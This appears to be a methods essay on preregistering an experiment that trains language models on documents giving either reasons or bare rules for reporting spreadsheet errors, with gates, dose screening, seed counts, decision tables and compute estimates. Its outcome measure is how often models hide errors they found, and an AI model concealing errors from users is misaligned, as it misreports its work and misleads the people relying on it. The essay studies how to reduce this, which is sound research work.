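After training on the documents, every model gets the same chat training. This includes 1,000 examples of an assistant reporting errors in spreadsheets, because documents sometimes affect behaviour only after the model is also trained on demonstrations. The examples fit both specifications.

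The team compares the reasons arm with the rules arm to answer its question. Comparing both with the unrelated arm shows whether either kind of document helped at all. The demonstrations arm is the positive control, and the team limits it to 400 examples to keep its effect close to the size they hope to detect.

### Thresholds set in advance

A gate is a condition that an experiment must meet before its result counts for or against the hypothesis. Some psychology journals already use gates. AMPPS, a journal of psychological methods, accepts some studies before the researchers collect data and publishes them whatever the outcome, as long as they pass the manipulation checks and positive controls specified beforehand. PsychOpen's *Registered Reports* guidelines also require such quality checks to be orthogonal to the hypothesis, so whether a study passes shouldn't depend on whether the hypothesis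 is true.

| Gate | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Corpus | At least 90% of documents in the reasons and rules arms express the rule, and no more than 3 of 300 sampled rules documents give a reason for it |
| Learning the rule | When a tool reveals an error, the reasons and rules models each report it at least 15 points more often than the unrelated models, and show at least half the gain of the demonstrations models |
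| Learning the reasons | Asked why an assistant should report an error in an unfamiliar setting, the reasons models give one of the specified reasons at least 25 points more often than the rules models |
| Sensitivity | The demonstrations models hide errors in at least 10 points fewer tasks than the unrelated models |
| Room to improve | The rules models still hide errors in at least 15% of tasks |
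| Damage | Every arm finishes at least 95% of tasks and scores within 3 points of the unrelated arm on general ability |

The second half of the corpus gate checks that the rules documents rarely include reasons, since a language model asked to write about a rule will often explain it. If a fifth of the rules documents contained reasons, the two arms would have received similar training, and a tie between them would mean little. If an audit of 300 documents finds 3 that contain reasons, the true share is below about 2.6%, with 95% confidence. The audit should also count scenes in which an assistant rechecks its work, because having more of them in one arm would give that arm an unfair advantage.

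The gate for learning the reasons could fail even if the training went perfectly. Pretraining data includes a great deal of text about honesty, so the rules models might produce the same reasons without being trained on them. The experiment would then have no contrast to test, and the team would need a rule with less familiar reasons.

### Ten runs to choose a dose

The team first trains ten models. Nine cover each combination of document type (reasons, rules or unrelated) and amount (30, 100 or 300 million tokens). The tenth is a demonstrations model trained on 100 million tokens of unrelated documents. The table shows how often each model reports an error after a tool reveals it.

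| Arm | 30M tokens | 100M tokens | 300M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 44% | 68% | 71% |
| Rules | 41% | 66% | 69% |
| Unrelated | 38% | 40% | 39% |
| Demonstrations | | 82% | |

The team picks the largest dose that passes the damage gate, provided the reporting rate in both the reasons and rules arms has risen by less than 5 points since the previous dose. Here that dose is 300 million tokens. The team deliberately goes past the dose at which the check levels off, because broader behaviour may need more training to change. If the rate were still climbing at 300 million, the team would test a larger dose before going on.

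At this stage, the team runs the 200 original tasks only on the demonstrations model and the unrelated model with the same dose, to see whether the test can detect an improvement. Neither result shows how reasons compare with rules. A colleague outside the team can hold the tasks until then. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of prompts for a language model, took a similar precaution and opened its test data only after freezing its plan.

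Choosing the dose by outcome would be a mistake. With one run per cell and a standard deviation of 8 points between runs, the measured advantage of reasons at each dose has a standard deviation of about 11 points. Even if the reasons had no effect, the best of the three doses would show an advantage of almost 10 points on average. Fresh runs would remove that exaggeration from the final estimate, but the team would still have chosen its dose largely by chance. It might also have dropped the idea if all three doses had looked bad.

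For the same reason, the final comparison does not include the ten models. Fukui ran a pilot on groups of AI agents given different amounts of safety instruction, with two simulations in each of 11 conditions. The pilot suggested four hypotheses, but the main experiment, with 15 simulations per condition, confirmed none of them.

### Thirty-two fresh runs

The team now trains eight new models in each arm at 300 million tokens. It applies the gates to arm averages, and the 90% interval for each required difference between arms must also exclude zero. Individual models that fail a check stay in the analysis, since discarding them would bias the comparison. Cambridge University Press guidelines require researchers to explain in advance how they will handle observations that fail a manipulation check.

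If the standard deviation between runs is again 8 points, the 90% interval extends about 7 points on each side of the observed advantage. That gives a simple reading:

- An advantage above 7 points shows that the reasons help.
- An advantage below 3 points rules out a 10-point benefit.
- Anything between 3 and 7 leaves the question open.

If the reasons really add nothing, the experiment has about a 77% chance of ruling out a 10-point benefit. It has the same chance of detecting a benefit if they add 10 points. Using twelve seeds per arm would raise both chances to about 90% but require 16 more runs.

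Suppose the unrelated models hide errors in 30% of tasks, the rules models in 22%, the reasons models in 20% and the demonstrations models in 15%. The reasons models' advantage over the rules models is 2 points, with an interval from −5 to 9. If the other gates pass, this counts against the hypothesis. The rules models beat the unrelated ones by 8 points, with an interval from 1 to 15, so teaching the rule did help.

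The team also runs the graded evaluations, which range from office work similar to that in the documents to tasks on unfamiliar subjects. It should expect smaller effects as the tests become less like the training. Jacob and colleagues cite a review of beginning reading programmes in which the average effect was 0.51 standard deviations on tests closely matched to the programme and only 0.06 on more general tests. The graded evaluations can help locate a failure, but the team answers the main question from the 200 tasks alone, because otherwise it could declare success on whichever test improved.

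### From results to conclusions

Jacob and colleagues look for explanations first in faults in the study's methods, then in how well the programme was delivered and what got in its way, and only then in the theory behind it. They call an effect "null" only if it is both small and precisely estimated. The team's decision table follows the same logic, and the team applies the first row that fits.

| Pattern | Conclusion | Next step |
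|---|---|---|
| The corpus fails its audit | Nothing yet about the rule or the reasons | Rewrite the documents before training |
| A learning gate fails | The documents did not teach the intended lesson at this dose | Change the documents or dose and screen again |
| The sensitivity, room or damage gate fails | The outcome test can't give a fair answer | Repair the test or the training |
| The reasons arm beats the rules arm, but the advantage is lost in later training | The reasons help, and this later training undoes the benefit | Change the later training and keep the reasons |
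| The reasons arm beats the rules arm, and the advantage lasts | The reasons help | Add them if the likely gain is large enough |
| All gates pass, and the advantage of reasons over rules is below 10 points, but the rules arm beats the unrelated arm | The rule helps, and the reasons add too little to justify the rewriting | Keep the rule as it is |
| All gates pass, and neither the reasons nor the rules arm improves on the unrelated arm by as much as 10 points | The models learned the rule, but it does not help enough in either wording | Try a different rule, such as one about checking work |
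| The interval for the main comparison includes both 0 and 10 | Undecided | Publish the result as inconclusive |

Comparisons with the unrelated arm can also be inconclusive. If the rules arm neither clearly beats the unrelated arm nor clearly stays within 10 points of it, the team can report what it learned about the reasons and say that the value of the rule is still unknown.

The rows about later training need an extra step. If the reasons arm does better, the team puts the 16 reasons and rules models through reinforcement learning on coding problems and tests them again. AMPPS asks researchers to write out such contingencies in advance. The team can conclude that the advantage was lost only if the interval for the drop excludes zero. If the advantage goes from 8 points (interval 1 to 15) to 6 points (interval −1 to 13), it is no longer statistically significant, but the 2-point drop is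 weak evidence of a loss.

### Putting the plan on record

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, methods and analysis before seeing the relevant data. The team registers the gates, the rule for choosing a dose and the decision table before the ten screening runs, then adds the chosen dose before the 32 main runs. According to guidelines from the *Journal of Consumer Research* (JCR, 2026), agreeing beforehand on what counts as a valid test is especially useful for controversial questions, because it prevents later arguments about changing the criteria.

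Liu and Tan (2026) point out in *TypedCSIP* that preregistration is still uncommon in language research. They preregistered a comparison of two ways to train a classifier of conflicts between Chinese laws, with 18 seeds and no option to add more. They generated the seeds from a hash of an earlier registration, so they couldn't pick favourable ones. To count as a success, their method had to gain at least 0.8 points on average, with lower confidence limits above zero. It gained 0.9 on one base model and 1.3 on another. This is a good rule for declaring success, but missing the threshold would not have shown that the method was useless, so a value-training team needs a rule for each conclusion it might want to draw.

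The plan also has to cover small details, such as how to handle unreadable answers. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) recommends setting in advance the rules for parsing outputs and the rate of invalid answers above which researchers will discard a model. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* goes further by requiring a separate set of results after any repair that changes how the experiment parses or scores answers.

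Before registering its analysis, the team should run it on simulated data. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of small language models, registered a test on five pairs of seeds in each of nine training conditions and required significance in all nine. With five pairs, a one-sided version of that test can reach significance only if all five differences point the same way, and a two-sided version can't reach it at all. A simulation would reveal such limits while the team can still change the plan.

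Where the team keeps the record also matters. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) acknowledges using timestamped files in its own repository instead of an outside registry. A digital fingerprint shows that a file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was made, but a team could have written several plans and revealed only one. A public registry makes that harder to hide.

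Readers also need to know which analyses the registration covers. Fukui's abstract describes four preregistered studies, but the methods section states that the first was exploratory. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) has clearer labels. It calls an analysis exploratory if the researchers fixed no decision rule in advance, and post hoc if they formulated the claim after seeing the result. It also lists every registered prediction with its outcome.

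In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained very small models that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", then lost the rule later in the same run. They registered 42 predictions about when models would keep or lose such rules. Of these, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored because a gate had failed. Reporting all 42 outcomes made the paper look less impressive than reporting only the successes would have, but it also made the paper much more useful.

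### Can anyone afford it?

Document training for the 42 runs takes less compute than their number suggests. The ten screening runs and 32 main runs together use about 11 billion tokens of documents. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the runs need about 2 × 10²¹ operations in total for a 30-billion-parameter model. At 400 trillion operations a second, that is about 1,400 hours on one GPU, or twice that if the team mixes in an equal amount of ordinary text.

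Reinforcement learning can take much more compute. In one run by Baines and colleagues, a 31-billion-parameter model wrote and tested code, and each step took about 80 minutes on eight GPUs. At that rate, the run's 64 steps would have used about 680 GPU-hours, nearly half as much as all the document training in the invented experiment. The team in the invented experiment therefore uses reinforcement learning only if there is an advantage to preserve.

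For a trillion-parameter model, the document training alone would take over 45,000 GPU-hours, which a large company could pay for but most university groups could not. Those groups can run the design on a smaller model, as long as that model itself passes the learning gates. The smallest model that Baines and colleagues trained followed their charter about 95% of the time after direct demonstrations, yet the charter documents hardly affected it. A positive control based on demonstrations would have passed, but a negative result for the documents would still have been weak evidence about larger models.

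For a pilot, the team can also save compute by adding the weight changes from document training to a public chat model, as Baines and colleagues did in early experiments. This avoids repeating the chat training. Fine-tuning one document-trained model eight times also takes little compute, but it doesn't count as eight runs. A company could register its prediction now and test it on the next large model it already plans to train.

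If eight seeds are still too many, the team can set a lower maximum. BMC Biology's *Registered Reports* guidelines allow this for studies that use Bayes factors, provided an inconclusive result at that size would still be important to the field. An experiment with two seeds per arm would rarely meet that condition.

### Do gates excuse every failure?

Six gates give an advocate of reasons six ways to dismiss a bad result. This is a serious problem if the advocate chooses the gates afterwards, but less so if a sceptic agrees to the thresholds beforehand, because the same gates can also disqualify a good result.

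In one experiment, Li and Sreedhar changed pronouns in the training text to destroy a rule that the models would otherwise have kept. At the middle dose, the rule disappeared in all three seeds, as they had predicted. But the change also damaged unrelated abilities in two of the three, so they recorded the prediction as unscoreable. Elsewhere in the project, they found that their method of counting evidence had missed all the girls' names in the web text. They could have used this to excuse two failed predictions, but they left both as failures.

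Their gates partly shielded one claim from testing. In a later experiment, an internal measurement was valid in only one of three seeds, so they couldn't apply part of a test that might have counted against the claim. Some shielding of this kind is unavoidable, and the best protection is to limit how often a team may fail a gate and try again.

### Are the checks good enough?

Passing a check shows only that a model does what the check measures. The invented team would learn that its models report errors revealed by a tool and can give the specified reasons, but not whether they "really" value honesty, and it shouldn't suggest in its conclusion that it had settled that question.

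A check can also show a change in the right direction that is too small. Li and Sreedhar tried to restore the lost pronoun rule by adding supporting text. At one dose, the models' internal preference for "she" over "he" became positive, as predicted, but only by 0.16 nats, compared with 2.4 to 3.7 in models that had kept the rule, and their behaviour didn't recover. A gate that required only a positive preference would have passed these models. So the invented team compares its document-trained models with models trained on demonstrations of error reporting, and requires at least half the gain seen in those models. The choice of half is a judgement, and a sceptic might reasonably demand more.

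### When to stop rescuing an idea

Repeated attempts will eventually produce a false success. If the reasons do nothing and each experiment has a 5% chance of suggesting that they help, the chance of at least one apparent success is 14% after three experiments and 40% after ten. The team therefore adopts this rule before it starts:

1. If a gate fails, the team may repair the fault and try again, up to three attempts in all. After the third, it reports that it could not carry out a fair test and stops.
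2. If every gate passes and the result counts against the hypothesis, the team may run one more experiment, aimed at the strongest remaining objection. If that result also counts against the hypothesis, it stops.
3. Any rescue must name a specific fault, cite evidence for it other than the disappointing outcome, and predict a number, as a fair version of Lakatos's standard would require.
4. The team reopens the question only if something relevant has changed, such as the arrival of a much more capable model.

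Li and Sreedhar followed something close to the second step. Their added text failed to restore the pronoun rule, but about a third of it had arrived after the models lost the rule, so the strongest objection was timing. They then preregistered a follow-up in which the models received the full amount of text before that point. None of the three models counted as recovered, though one kept the rule while the supporting text lasted and then lost it.

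Kim (2019), in *Making Every Study Count*, argues that failed replications of education programmes can reveal hidden moderators, which are differences in context that determine whether a programme works. A value-training team might similarly notice that the reasons helped only in tasks with a named client. That pattern is worth testing in a new, separately registered experiment with fresh runs, but the original result is still negative.

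### What to publish

A published negative result should include:

- the hypothesis, the smallest effect of interest and the registered plan, with every later change and its date;
- the specification, a sample of the documents and the audit results for each clause;
- the amount and order of training that each model actually received, including later stages;
- the results of every gate, including those that failed;
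- the outcome for every run and seed, with unfinished tasks counted separately;
- the confidence interval for the effect and the smallest benefit it rules out;
- the number of earlier attempts, including any the team abandoned, and why.

Teams will be most tempted to leave out the last item. AMPPS publicly records the withdrawal of any study it has provisionally accepted, with a brief reason, and doesn't let researchers withdraw only the experiments they dislike. AI companies have no equivalent, so outsiders usually can't tell how many attempts a team made before the result it published.
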